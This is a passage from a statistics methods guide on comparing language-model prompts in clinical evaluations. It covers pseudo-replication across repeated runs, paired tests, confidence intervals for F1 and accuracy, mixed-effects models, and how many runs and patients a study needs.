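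Researchers must not treat each run as a separate set of patients. Suppose prompts A and B each gave the same answers in every run. Five runs would turn the six-to-four split into 30 to 20, with p = .20. Ten runs would make it 60 to 40, with p = .057, and 20 runs would make it 120 to 80, with p = .006. The extra runs would add no evidence about new patients, because the results would still come from the same ten people.

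In *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used a sounder procedure. They ran each model three times on 207 radiology cases, took a majority vote for each case and compared the votes with McNemar's test. Gemma 4 31B gave the same answer in all three runs for every case, but McNemar's test still applies because it doesn't depend on variation between runs. Gemma's lead of 21 cases over the smallest model, Qwen3.5 9B, was statistically significant, but its lead of four cases over GPT-5-mini was not.

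Another task in the study by Munim and colleagues shows that pseudo-replication can occur without repeated runs. Models graded 1,315 diagnoses and treatment plans on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared the models' errors across cases with the signed-rank test. The cases came from only 125 patients, about ten or eleven each, and the researchers mention no adjustment for this in describing the test. Averaging the results for each patient and then testing across the 125 averages would avoid the problem.

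### Testing each patient's average over the runs

Averaging each patient's runs keeps information that a majority vote discards. For each patient, the researcher calculates the share of correct runs for A and for B, subtracts one from the other, and applies a paired t-test to the 200 differences. McNemar's test does not apply, because a patient's result can be 0.2 or 0.6 as well as 0 or 1.

In the constructed example, the mean difference is .010 and the standard error for new patients is .0130, so t = .77 and p is about .44. The unpaired t-test on the ten run accuracies uses the same 2,000 answers and gives p = .03.

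*Code Isn't Memory* used this design, with coding tasks in place of patients and a signed-rank test across tasks. Adding a searchable index of the code raised one agent's solve rate from 41.9% to 50.4% (p = .003 across 80 tasks). With only three paired runs, a signed-rank test on the run scores could not have given a p-value below .25, so testing across tasks gave the study more power.

The comparison with a rival agent shows the opposite pattern. The agent with the index solved 48.8%, 53.6% and 48.8% of tasks in its three runs, and the rival solved 44.4%, 45.7% and 45.7%. An unpaired t-test on these six scores gives p of about .04, but the published p-value across 78 tasks was .087. A run-level analysis would therefore have reported a significant difference that the test across tasks does not support.

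The choice between the t-test and the signed-rank test matters a little more here than it does for single answers, because differences between averages can have a mean of zero without being symmetric. Suppose B is right in one more run out of five than A for 30 patients, while for six others A is right in all five runs and B in none. The two prompts have the same average accuracy, since 30 × .2 = 6 × 1, so the t-test gives t = 0. The signed-rank test gives p of about .02 in favor of B, because the ranks of B's 30 small gains add up to more than the ranks of its six complete failures.

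The t-test's normal approximation is also less reliable than one would expect with 200 patients when few of them are discordant. Most of the 200 differences are then 0, and the test depends on the remaining ones, perhaps 10 or 20.

### Permutation tests for F1

F1 is calculated for a group of patients, not for each patient, so a paired permutation test compares the prompts' F1 scores on the whole group. The researcher repeatedly picks patients at random, swaps the two prompts' answers for each of them, and recalculates the difference in F1. If the two prompts are interchangeable, the swapped data sets are as likely as the real one. The p-value is the share of swapped data sets in which the difference in F1 is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

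In the constructed example, suppose the majority votes give prompt A 18 true positives and prompt B 20, with 12 false positives each. The F1 scores are then .600 and .645, a difference of .045. Six of the ten discordant patients have the condition, and B finds four of them and A the other two. The remaining four do not have it, and each prompt wrongly flags two of them.

Swapping the answers matters only for the 10 patients on whom the prompts disagree, so there are just 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, and all of them can be counted. The difference in F1 is at least .045 in either direction in 554 of them, so p = .54. The same procedure applied to accuracy would give .75, the same p-value as the exact McNemar test. The p-value is lower for F1 because a positive case affects F1 more than a false positive does, and B's advantage is entirely among the positive cases.

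The same test can compare average F1 over the five runs instead of the F1 of the majority votes. It should swap all five of a patient's A answers with all five of that patient's B answers at once, because swapping each run separately would again treat one patient as five.

A permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of F1, but its null hypothesis is that A and B have the same chances of success for each patient, which is stronger than having the same F1 overall. Two prompts that fail on different patients could have equal F1 and still violate this hypothesis. The test also gives a p-value without an interval, so it does not show which differences in F1 are compatible with the data.

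A researcher can also test the two classes separately. Among the 30 positive cases, four patients favor B and two favor A, so the exact McNemar test for a difference in sensitivity gives p = .69. Among the other 170 patients, two favor each method, so p = 1 for specificity. These results are easier to interpret than a p-value for F1 because they separate differences in sensitivity from differences in specificity. However, the sensitivity result depends on only six patients, the positive cases on which A and B disagree.

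### Bootstrap intervals

The paired bootstrap is a common way to get an interval for a difference in F1. The researcher draws 200 patients at random from the 200 in the study, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps both prompts' answers for each patient drawn. The researcher calculates the difference in F1 for this sample, repeats the process several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Ali and colleagues used 5,000 such samples to check their McNemar results on accuracy.

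With several runs, resampling a patient should include that patient's results from every run. Resampling the runs while keeping the patients fixed gives an interval that applies only to these 200 patients.

With a normal approximation, the interval for the constructed example is roughly −.07 to .16, and a bootstrap should give much the same. The t interval from the five paired run scores was .030 to .056, about one-ninth as wide. The data on 200 patients are therefore consistent with B having a much higher F1 (by .16) or a clearly lower one (by .07).

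The number of positive cases also varies between bootstrap samples, usually from 20 to 40 in the example, where the original dataset has 30. Researchers who fixed the number of positive cases in advance, by selecting 30 patients with the condition and 170 without it, should resample the two groups separately.

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. In his simulations of paired yes/no data, a 95% bootstrap interval for the difference between two methods contained the true difference 63% of the time with 15 items, 83% with 50 and 89% with 100. A bootstrap sample can contain only patients who are in the study, so if all the discordant patients happen to favor B, even if there are only one or two, every sample will show B ahead or tied.

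The same bootstrap intervals did better on real data. When he drew small samples from published benchmark results, their coverage was 83% with 15 items, 94% with 50 and 95.5% with 100. The simulated data included many extreme cases, such as methods with a 2% success rate and pairs in which almost every disagreement favored one side. Simulated coverage was also much better for numerical scores, at 92% with 15 items and 94.5% with 100.

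Clinical data with few positive cases are closer to the extreme simulations, so researchers who bootstrap F1 on such data should treat the interval as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

### Intervals that work on small samples

The simplest 95% confidence interval for an accuracy p on N patients is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), which relies on the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. For each simulation, they drew a true accuracy at random between 0 and 1, generated right and wrong answers from it, and checked whether the interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time.

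The formula fails most visibly near 0 and 1, where many clinical scores lie. If a prompt finds 29 of 30 positive cases, the formula gives an interval for sensitivity from .90 to 1.03, which extends past the highest possible value. If the prompt finds all 30, the interval has zero width, even though the true sensitivity could be lower than 1. The Wilson intervals for these two cases are .83 to .99 and .89 to 1. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, both of which came close to 95% coverage in their simulations, even on very small data sets.

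A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. Its advantage for F1 is that it does not require F1 to be an average. The recipe from Bowyer and colleagues has three steps:

1. Add 1 to each of the four counts in the confusion matrix.
2. Draw several thousand sets of four proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with those counts. This distribution generates proportions that add up to 1 and are compatible with the data.
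3. Calculate F1 for each set and take the middle 95%.

For prompt A's first run, the counts become 19 true positives, 13 false positives, 13 false negatives and 159 true negatives. This gives an F1 interval of about .44 to .72, around an observed score of .600. In their simulations, intervals of this kind had close to the intended coverage, while bootstrap intervals for F1 had too little coverage.

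These simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same uniform prior that the method assumes. When they used data that did not match the prior, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than those from the central limit theorem. The prior matters more when there are very few positive cases. Adding one patient to each cell hardly changes 18 true positives, but it would turn a perfect result of three true positives and no errors into four true positives, one false positive and one false negative.

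The recipe gives an interval for one prompt. Two prompts whose F1 intervals overlap may still differ, because both classified the same patients and checking for overlap does not account for that pairing.

For the difference in accuracy between two prompts, Arawjo's simulations favor an interval that Bonett and Price proposed. It adds one patient to each of the two discordant groups and two to the total:

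- p₁ = (patients only B gets right + 1) / (N + 2)
- p₂ = (patients only A gets right + 1) / (N + 2)
- interval = p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (N + 2))

With six and four discordant patients out of 200, p₁ is 7/202 and p₂ is 5/202. The interval for B's advantage in accuracy runs from −.024 to .043, or about five fewer correctly classified patients to nine more. If the two prompts agreed on all 200 patients, the ordinary formula would give an interval of zero width, while this formula would give ±.014.

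Bowyer and colleagues have a Bayesian method for paired differences, and Arawjo compared the two on samples of 15 to 100 items:

| | Bonett-Price | Bayesian paired method |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage of 95% intervals | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Worst coverage in any setting | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Type I error | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Power | 20.4% | 24.4% |

Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval because it has a better worst case and is faster. It has lower power than the Bayesian method, though, and both methods are more cautious than necessary on average. A researcher who worries about missing a real improvement could reasonably choose the Bayesian method for a sample of 50 patients. For the 200 patients in the constructed example, Arawjo's finding that the Bayesian method gets worse above about 125 items is a good reason to use Bonett-Price. The Bayesian method probably gets worse because it approximates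 its answer by drawing 10,000 guesses from the prior and keeping those that fit the data, and fewer guesses fit as the data grow.

None of these comparisons covers repeated runs. Arawjo's software includes versions of the Wilson and Bonett-Price intervals for data from several runs, but he leaves their validation to future work. Until they are validated, researchers can calculate the standard intervals from each patient's majority vote, or use a t interval on each patient's average. In Arawjo's simulations with one score per item, the t interval for differences between numerical scores had coverage of about 95% at every sample size.

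A Bayesian analysis can also estimate the probability that B is the more accurate prompt, which a p-value does not measure. If a researcher considers every possible share of discordant patients favoring B equally plausible before seeing the data, a six-to-four split in B's favor gives a 73% probability that B is more accurate. That is weak evidence for B, but a reader who sees only p = .75 might conclude that the prompts are equally good.

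### Mixed-effects models

The methods above reduce each patient's runs to a single result before testing. A mixed-effects model uses every answer from every run and estimates the sources of variation together. For right/wrong answers, it is usually a logistic regression of this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = average for A + advantage of B + patient term + patient-by-prompt term + run term.

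The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The "advantage of B" term applies only to B's answers. The patient term allows some notes to be harder than others for both prompts, and the patient-by-prompt term allows a note to suit one prompt's wording better than the other's. The run term covers anything that affects all the patients in one run, such as a change in the provider's system or a new set of examples in the prompt. The model treats the patient, patient-by-prompt and run terms as random draws and estimates how much each varies.

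Researchers often leave out the patient-by-prompt term, which brings pseudo-replication back. With only a patient term, the model accounts for some notes being harder than others but assumes that B's advantage is the same on every note. Ten runs in which B succeeds on one patient and A fails then count as ten pieces of evidence for B, and the p-value will shrink as the number of runs grows, as in a run-level test.

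These models are difficult to fit to small clinical data sets, which Arawjo gives as one reason why AI evaluations need their own tools. In the constructed example, all ten answers are correct for most patients, so the data cannot show whether their notes are easy or extremely easy. The estimate of how much patients differ then depends on the assumption that patient difficulty follows a normal distribution. Five runs are also too few to estimate the variation between runs well. Software often gives a warning or an estimated variance of exactly 0, and the researcher may drop the patient-by-prompt term to remove the warning.

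The model estimates B's advantage as an odds ratio for a typical patient, which is not the difference in accuracy across all patients and does not directly measure any difference in F1.

For a simple comparison of two prompts, with the same number of runs for every patient, a mixed model adds little to the simpler methods. A linear mixed model with both patient terms gives essentially the same result as the t-test on patient averages. Mixed models are useful for more complicated designs, such as those with several notes per patient, incomplete runs, several hospitals, or several paraphrases of each prompt.

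Simpler methods also become less reliable when each patient contributes several notes or questions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with grouped questions, such as several about the same passage of text. A standard adjustment for grouped data, which widens the standard error according to how strongly the answers within a group agree, still gave too little coverage in small samples. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the groups achieved the intended coverage at every sample size.

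### When a run-level test is the right one

A run-level test is appropriate if the patients in the test set are the only ones of interest. For example, a research team may need to extract one variable from the notes of 200 participants in a finished trial. If the team has correct labels for all 200, it does not need a language model, but a methods researcher may still want to know which prompt does better on those notes. Similarly, developers of public benchmarks often want to rank models on a fixed set of questions.

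Monitoring is another such case. Suppose a hospital keeps 200 labeled notes as a reference set and runs its prompt on them five times before and five times after the provider updates the model. The hospital wants to know whether the model's behavior changed, so it should keep the notes the same and compare the run scores with an unpaired t-test. A significant result means that the behavior changed, though possibly on only one or two notes.

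Run scores are also the right data for studying consistency. Chen and colleagues found that the smaller model varied about twice as much between runs, which no patient-level test on majority votes would have detected. A hospital using the smaller model would therefore gain more from querying it several times per patient.

Even in these cases, researchers should keep the individual answers, which show which patients are responsible for a difference.

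A run can also be a legitimate unit if each run uses different patients. The researcher could divide the 200 patients into five groups of 40 and compare A and B once on each group. The five differences in F1 would then reflect variation between patients as well as between runs. But each group would contain only about six positive cases, so one missed case would change sensitivity by about .17 and the F1 scores would be very noisy.

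Many clinical studies fall between the two extremes because they test a substantial part of the population of interest. The between-patient variance then shrinks by the share of the population already tested. Chen and colleagues tested 100 of the 1,098 eligible patients in their clinic, so the reduction for a registry of all 1,098 would be only 9%. For a rare disease, the reduction can be much larger. If the 200 patients in the constructed example came from a national registry of 250, the between-patient variance would be only a fifth of its usual size. With five runs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy for the whole registry would be .0071, compared with .0045 for the tested patients alone and .0130 for new patients. B's lead of .010 would still not be significant.

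## How many runs and how many patients are needed

A team can measure each prompt's average score on its test patients more precisely by running the prompt more times, but how well the result supports claims about other patients depends on how many patients are in the test set.

Both calculations use the same reasoning. A difference is significant at the two-sided 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time. For 80% power, the usual target, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. The sample size is therefore 2.80² ≈ 7.85 times the variance of one paired difference, divided by the square of the difference the team wants to detect. For 90% power, the multiplier is 10.5.

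### The number of runs

For paired runs, the formula is

n ≈ 7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences / difference sought)².

A t-test on a few runs has a higher threshold than 1.96, and adding two runs to the formula's result roughly corrects for this. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of .03 and the team wants to detect a mean difference of .02, the formula gives 17.7 runs, and the correction raises that to about 20.

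| Standard deviation of the differences | Runs to detect .05 | Runs to detect .02 | Runs to detect .01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .02 | 4 | 10 | 34 |
| .03 | 5 | 20 | 73 |
| .04 | 7 | 34 | 128 |

The signed-rank test needs slightly more runs than the t-test when the differences are normal. It always needs at least six, because with five or fewer its two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.05.

In the constructed example, each prompt's F1 has a standard deviation of .018 between runs. If the runs are unrelated, the difference in F1 between two prompts has a standard deviation of about .025. Detecting the example's gap of .043 takes about five runs of each prompt, so its five runs were just enough. Detecting a gap of .02 would take about 15.

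### Why a pilot of three runs is a poor guide

The formula needs a standard deviation, and a small pilot gives a very imprecise estimate of it. Suppose three paired runs give a standard deviation of .03. The 95% confidence interval for the true value is then .016 to .19, so the number of runs required to detect a difference of .02 could be from 7 to about 700.

Three-run pilots also underestimate the standard deviation more often than they overestimate it. If the true value is .03, about 63% of these pilots will give a lower one, and 39% will estimate less than half the true variance. A team whose pilot gives exactly half the true variance would plan 11 runs instead of 20, and its study would have a power of about 50%.

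A pilot of ten runs narrows the interval for the standard deviation to between .021 and .055, so the number of runs needed could still be between 11 and 61. A team with only three pilot runs can plan for a bad case by multiplying the standard deviation by 2.1, which gives its upper 80% confidence limit. In this example, that means about 80 runs.

The answers for individual patients give a much better estimate of run-to-run variance. Three runs of two prompts on 200 patients produce 1,200 answers, and the method described earlier uses all of them. In the constructed example, the variance in the accuracy difference averages .02 per patient, so the standard deviation of the difference across paired runs is √(.02/200) = .01. For F1, the team can simulate runs by drawing each patient's answer according to how often the model gave it in the pilot. With three pilot runs, this simulation understates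 the variance by about a third, so the team should multiply the simulated variance by 1.5. Both methods assume that patients' answers vary independently within a run, which fails if the provider changes the model between runs.

### Published calculations

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 setups of AI agents that fix software bugs ten times each on 500 tasks. The standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

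Their formula is for unpaired runs, so it has a multiplier of 15.7 instead of 7.85 and uses the standard deviation of a single agent's scores. It also treats that standard deviation as known, which makes the smallest entries in their table too low. For a 5-point improvement at the median standard deviation, the table gives two runs per agent, but a t-test on that many runs would have a power of about 45%. For a 10-point improvement it gives one run per agent, which is too few for any t-test. The figure of nine runs is nearly right, since the small-sample correction adds only one.

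Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the number of runs needed in their data. One agent had the same average success rate at temperature 0 as at its recommended setting, but its standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. By their formula, detecting a 1-point improvement would then take 23 runs instead of 8.

Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each combination of model, reasoning method and task 30 times in *ReasonBENCH*. In their power analysis, they first calculated that a two-sample t-test could detect a 5-point difference with 90% power only if the standard deviation between runs was at most 2.1 points. They then calculated that it would take nine runs to show that a true standard deviation of 4 points exceeds this limit, and chose 30 to leave a wide margin.

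Nine runs can therefore show that a method is noisy, but showing that one method beats another can take more. With a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power takes about 11 runs per method, and 30 runs can detect a difference of about 3 points. Potatmitis and colleagues also found that the median width of the 95% intervals for the average score was about 5 points with three runs, between 2.3 and 3.2 points with ten, and under 2 points with 30. These intervals describe variation between reruns on the same questions, and one of the six tasks had only 50 questions.

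The number of runs needed can also be calculated from their win rates. On one task the best reasoning method outscored its nearest rival in 77% of paired runs. If the differences are normally distributed, a 77% win rate means the average lead is 0.74 standard deviations, and confirming it takes about 17 paired runs. A win rate of 88%, which they found for two models, takes about eight.

Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, show how one bad run can affect the results of a small study. They trained networks to judge the angles of surfaces in computer-generated images, using five training seeds per method, and recorded each network's worst error. With their new method, the worst error was between 19° and 28° for four seeds and 44° for the fifth. Three of the four comparisons with older methods were not significant.

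They then simulated the test by resampling the observed seeds. If the older methods' errors were 1.5 times as large, a Mann-Whitney test would have a .33 probability of detecting this with five seeds, .69 with ten and .84 with 15. When they reran the experiment with 15 seeds, all four comparisons were significant at p = .002 or below. The simulation relied on five observed values per method, so it had the same weakness as a small pilot. Without the 44° seed, the estimated power would have been higher. Each seed here trains a new network, whereas repeated runs of one prompt usually vary far less, unless the prompt occasionally collapses.

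Nugent and Deng reported the original study and the larger one separately, which is good practice. A researcher who tests after five runs, sees p = .08, adds five more and tests again has two chances of a false positive. Testing twice in this way raises the Type I error rate to about 8%, and testing five times raises it to about 14%. The team should fix the number of runs in advance or use a stricter threshold for each test.

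### How clinical studies choose their number of runs

Clinical studies rarely seem to calculate how many runs they need. They usually choose three, for general reasons. The protocol *Large Language Models in German Continuing Medical Education Assessments* sets three runs "to account for stochastic variability". *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, a study of abnormal cervical screening results, ran every scenario three times because earlier benchmarks had found that accurate models are not always consistent. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* limited repeated runs to 24 cases, 30% of its cohort, because people had to evaluate each output.

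Three runs can show that a model's answers vary, but they often miss variation in a particular answer. If a model gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time, all three runs will look safe 73% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the unsafe answer at least once. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* recommends repeating high-risk prompts at least three to five times and reporting how rare safety failures vary. Even five safe answers in five runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

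Studies of repeatability sometimes use many more runs. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* ran five diagnostic prompts 100 times on each of 608 cases with three models, for a total of 912,000 answers. A hundred runs per case are enough to estimate, to within a few percentage points, how often a model changes its answer to that case.

Another way to choose the number of runs is to check whether adding more changes the result. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* used agreement between repeated answers as a sign that a diagnosis was correct. For Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation between agreement and accuracy rose from .35 with five repetitions to about .51 with 15. For GPT-5, the correlation for one measure of agreement rose only from .38 to .41, and for GPT-4o no correlation was significant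 at any number of repetitions. The right number of runs therefore depends on the model as well as the purpose.

### The number of patients

For one yes/no answer per patient from each prompt, the sample size for McNemar's test is

N = (1.96 × √d + .84 × √(d − g²))² / g²,

where d is the share of discordant patients and g is the gain in accuracy.

If 5% of patients are discordant and the gain is 1 percentage point, the formula gives about 3,900 patients. About 196 of them would be discordant, with B right on 118 and A on 78. The majority votes in the constructed example have the same proportions, with B right on six of the ten discordant patients. Confirming a gain of that size would take nearly 20 times as many patients as the example has.

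If 10% of patients are discordant and the gain is 5 points, about 310 patients are enough. Only about 31 of them would be discordant, but they would split three to one in B's favor, which is much easier to distinguish from an even split than a smaller imbalance would be.

A paired comparison needs fewer patients than a comparison of two separate groups. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied the paired and unpaired sample-size formulas to 40 pairs of models on leaderboard data. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. This ratio equals 1 / (1 − correlation between the two models' scores), so it should be larger for two prompts given to one model, whose scores should be more correlated. In the constructed example, the correlation is about .76, so the unpaired formula would require about 4.2 times as many patients.

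For studies with several runs, Miller gives a formula that includes both sources of variation:

N = 7.85 × (between-patient variance + run-to-run variance / K) / g².

With the example's variances of .03 and .02, the required number of patients is roughly:

| Gain in accuracy | 1 run per prompt | 5 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,920 | 2,670 | 2,510 | 2,360 |
| 2 points | 980 | 670 | 630 | 590 |
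| 3 points | 440 | 300 | 280 | 260 |

Comparing more prompts requires more patients. With four prompts and a Bonferroni correction for all six pairs, the multiplier rises from 7.85 to 12.1, so the study needs about 50% more patients. Having several notes per patient also increases the required sample size. In the reading test that Miller analyzed, grouping tripled the standard error, so the same precision would take nine times as many questions.

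The formula also gives the smallest gain that a fixed test set can detect. With 200 patients and five runs, that gain is 2.80 × .0130 = .037, or about seven patients, whereas B's observed lead is two patients. If B's true advantage were .010, the study would have a power of about 12%. Any significant lead for B would also overstate its advantage, because a lead has to reach .026 to be significant, more than twice the true value.

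In one of Miller's examples, the variance between runs is three times the variance between questions, and raising the number of runs from one to ten on 198 questions lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In another, detecting a 3-point gain takes 969 questions. Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, and few clinical test sets are close to that size.

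Cost can settle the number of runs when a team has plenty of notes but must pay for labels. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs is

K = √((cost of labeling a patient / cost of one run on that patient) × (run-to-run variance / between-patient variance)),

where one run covers both prompts. If a label costs 100 times as much as a run, the example's variances give K = √(100 × .02/.03), or about eight. The exact choice hardly matters. Any number from three to 20 gives a total cost within 8% of the minimum, while a single run costs 44% more. The habit of using three to ten runs is therefore sensible for claims about new patients, provided the analysis counts patients.

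Clinical studies sometimes calculate how many cases they need. *Comparative performance of four large language models in generating evidence-based exercise prescriptions* used the program G*Power, which gave a minimum of 24 patient profiles, and included 30. It took the effect size from Cohen's conventions and earlier studies. Assuming a conventional "medium" effect makes the calculation possible, but it does not show whether a difference of that size would matter to patients.

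*Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy*, a study of two tropical diseases, used 12 cases per disease and reports an estimated 80% power to detect an effect equivalent to a rise in accuracy from 50% to 78%. If each case had a single right or wrong answer, this estimate is far too optimistic. The rise amounts to three or four cases out of 12, but a two-sided exact test needs at least six discordant cases, all favoring the same prompt, so the power would be below 10%. The paper recommends 50 to 100 cases per disease. If the prompts disagreed on 20% of cases, a study could detect a gain of about 17 points with 50 cases and about 12 points with 100.

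### Positive cases are the bottleneck

Only 30 of the 200 patients have the condition, and sensitivity is calculated from those 30 alone. The 95% interval for the sensitivity of prompt A's first run is therefore wide, about 42% to 75%, and adding 1,000 patients without the condition would not narrow it.

| Margin of error for a sensitivity near 60% | Positive cases | Patients at 15% prevalence | Patients at 5% prevalence |
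|---|---|---|---|
| ±15 points | 41 | 273 | 820 |
| ±10 points | 93 | 620 | 1,860 |
| ±5 points | 369 | 2,460 | 7,380 |

When comparing two sensitivities, the McNemar formula uses only positive cases. In the constructed example's majority votes, the prompts disagree on six of the 30 positive cases, and B finds two more than A. Detecting a gain of that size (6.7 points) would take about 350 positive cases, or 2,340 patients at the same prevalence. Detecting a 10-point gain would take about 155 positive cases.

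In *CausalOdyssey*, a study of rare diseases, Chen (2026) tested a system that uses a language model to reorder a list of possible diagnoses. The study included 1,122 patients from four collections. In one experiment, the model answered three times for each patient and the system took a majority vote. In the smallest collection, 40 patients with extremely rare diseases, the share whose correct diagnosis came first rose from 27.5% to 42.5%, a net gain of six patients (from 11 to 17).

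Chen describes the gain as within noise, and results from the other collections support this. Voting lowered the score by 1.8 points among 624 patients with metabolic diseases and by 0.3 points among 370 patients from published case reports. It raised the score by the equivalent of one patient among 88 patients with inflammatory diseases. Overall, the score fell by about 0.4 points.

McNemar's test on the 40 patients would give p = .031 if six patients went from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, .070 if the counts were seven and one, and .109 if they were eight and two. Even the first result would not be significant after correcting for tests on four collections. If the two versions disagreed on a quarter of the patients, a study of 40 would have 80% power only for gains above 20 percentage points.

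Chen also measured how much scores vary between runs when nothing relevant changes. Only the first of the system's four model-based steps affects the ranking, so Chen removed each of the other three in turn and reran the system on the 624 metabolic patients. The score still changed by up to 2.4 points, or 15 patients, because the model's answers varied between runs. The largest change had a p-value of .063 and could easily have been mistaken for an effect of removing the step.

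### When labels are scarce

A hospital may have thousands of notes but be able to label only a few hundred. For a yes/no question, the team can run both prompts on all the notes and label only those on which the prompts disagree, because McNemar's test uses only those notes. A study of 3,900 patients with 5% discordant would need about 196 labels, fewer than the 200 in the constructed example.

The labelers should not know which prompt gave which answer. These notes are also likely to be ambiguous, so a second labeler is more useful here than on ordinary notes. This design shows which prompt is better, but estimating either prompt's accuracy or sensitivity still requires labels for a random sample of all the notes.

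A team can also use unlabeled notes to measure the share of discordant patients, an input to the McNemar formula, before deciding whether the study is feasible.

The team can also make better use of its labels by deliberately including more positive cases, for example by searching for patients with a billing code for the condition. This narrows the confidence interval for sensitivity, but the team then has to reweight the patients to the real prevalence before calculating precision or F1. The added cases may also be unusually easy to classify, since a condition with a billing code probably appears clearly in the notes.

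### When no more patients exist

For rare diseases, the test set may already include every available patient, but averaging several runs still helps. In the constructed example, five runs on 200 patients are as informative as one run on about 290 patients, and unlimited runs on the same 200 would be as informative as one run on about 330.

For prompts that ask for a one-word answer, Miller recommends reading the model's probability for each possible answer instead of sampling. A single pass gives the patient's expected score, with no sampling variance between runs. This requires a provider that reports the probabilities, and it does not work for chain-of-thought prompts, where the answer depends on the reasoning before it.

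Hospitals can pool their patients to get more positive cases without sharing notes, because each can run both prompts locally and send only its counts of discordant patients. But a pooled result can hide large differences between sites. Chen compared the full system with a simpler ranking program that used no language model. Over all 1,122 patients, the system ranked the correct diagnosis first for 35.3% and the simpler program for 36.3% (p = .58).

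| Collection | With the language model | Simpler program |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolic diseases (624 patients) | 43.6% | 27.6% |
| Published case reports (370) | 27.0% | 53.0% |
| Extremely rare diseases (40) | 27.5% | 57.5% |

The simpler program's advantage on case reports came partly from a reference database that had drawn on some of the same reports. Even so, the pooled figures would badly mislead a clinic for metabolic diseases. Researchers who pool sites should also publish each site's results.

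### Choosing a difference that matters

Every formula above needs a difference to detect, and the team should choose the smallest one that would change its decision. A hospital that processes 10,000 notes a year at 15% prevalence has 1,500 positive cases, so a 5-point gain in sensitivity would find 75 more of them. If the team would switch prompts to find 75 more cases but not to find 15, its smallest difference of interest is between 1 and 5 points. The team should write this figure down before seeing any scores. Using the observed difference instead is circular, and significant differences in small studies tend to be exaggerated.

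Fixing a difference in advance also lets the team test for equivalence, with that difference as the margin. The null hypothesis is that the prompts differ by at least the margin, so rejecting it is evidence that they perform similarly. A large p-value from an ordinary test is not evidence of equal performance. The usual equivalence test uses two one-sided tests, one to check that the difference is below the margin and one to check that it is above minus the margin. The team can declare equivalence at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between these two limits.

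In the constructed example, B's advantage in accuracy over five runs is .010, and the 90% interval for new patients is about −.01 to .03. The prompts are equivalent with a margin of ±5 points but not with a margin of ±2 points. If B is cheaper to run, the hospital may only need to know that B is not much worse than A. This calls for a non-inferiority test, which uses only the lower end of the interval. B passes with a margin of 2 points.

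Equivalence takes at least as much data as a difference does. If two prompts are truly equal, the number of patients needed for 80% power is

N = 8.56 × (between-patient variance + run-to-run variance / K) / margin².

With five runs and a margin of ±2 points, this gives about 730 patients, compared with 670 to detect a 2-point gain.

The choice of measure is crucial when there are few positive cases. In the example, a margin of ±5 points in accuracy allows one prompt to classify ten fewer patients correctly than the other. If all ten are positive cases, its sensitivity is 33 points lower, yet the two prompts still count as equivalent. The 90% interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from about −8 to 21 points, which is too wide to establish equivalence within any margin a clinician would accept.

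### Reporting an interval without a verdict

Some studies are too small to show either a difference or equivalence, whichever test the team chooses. The team can still publish the estimate with its 95% interval without declaring a winner. In the example, the interval for accuracy runs from −.016 to .036, so B could classify anywhere from about three fewer to about seven more patients correctly per 200. B's sensitivity could be anywhere from 11 percentage points lower to 23 points higher.

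Such a result is inconclusive, but it does show that B is very unlikely to be 10 points more accurate than A. A hospital that would switch to B only for a gain of that size can therefore keep using A. Researchers can also combine several small studies later if each one reports the number of discordant patients in each direction, separately for patients with and without the condition.
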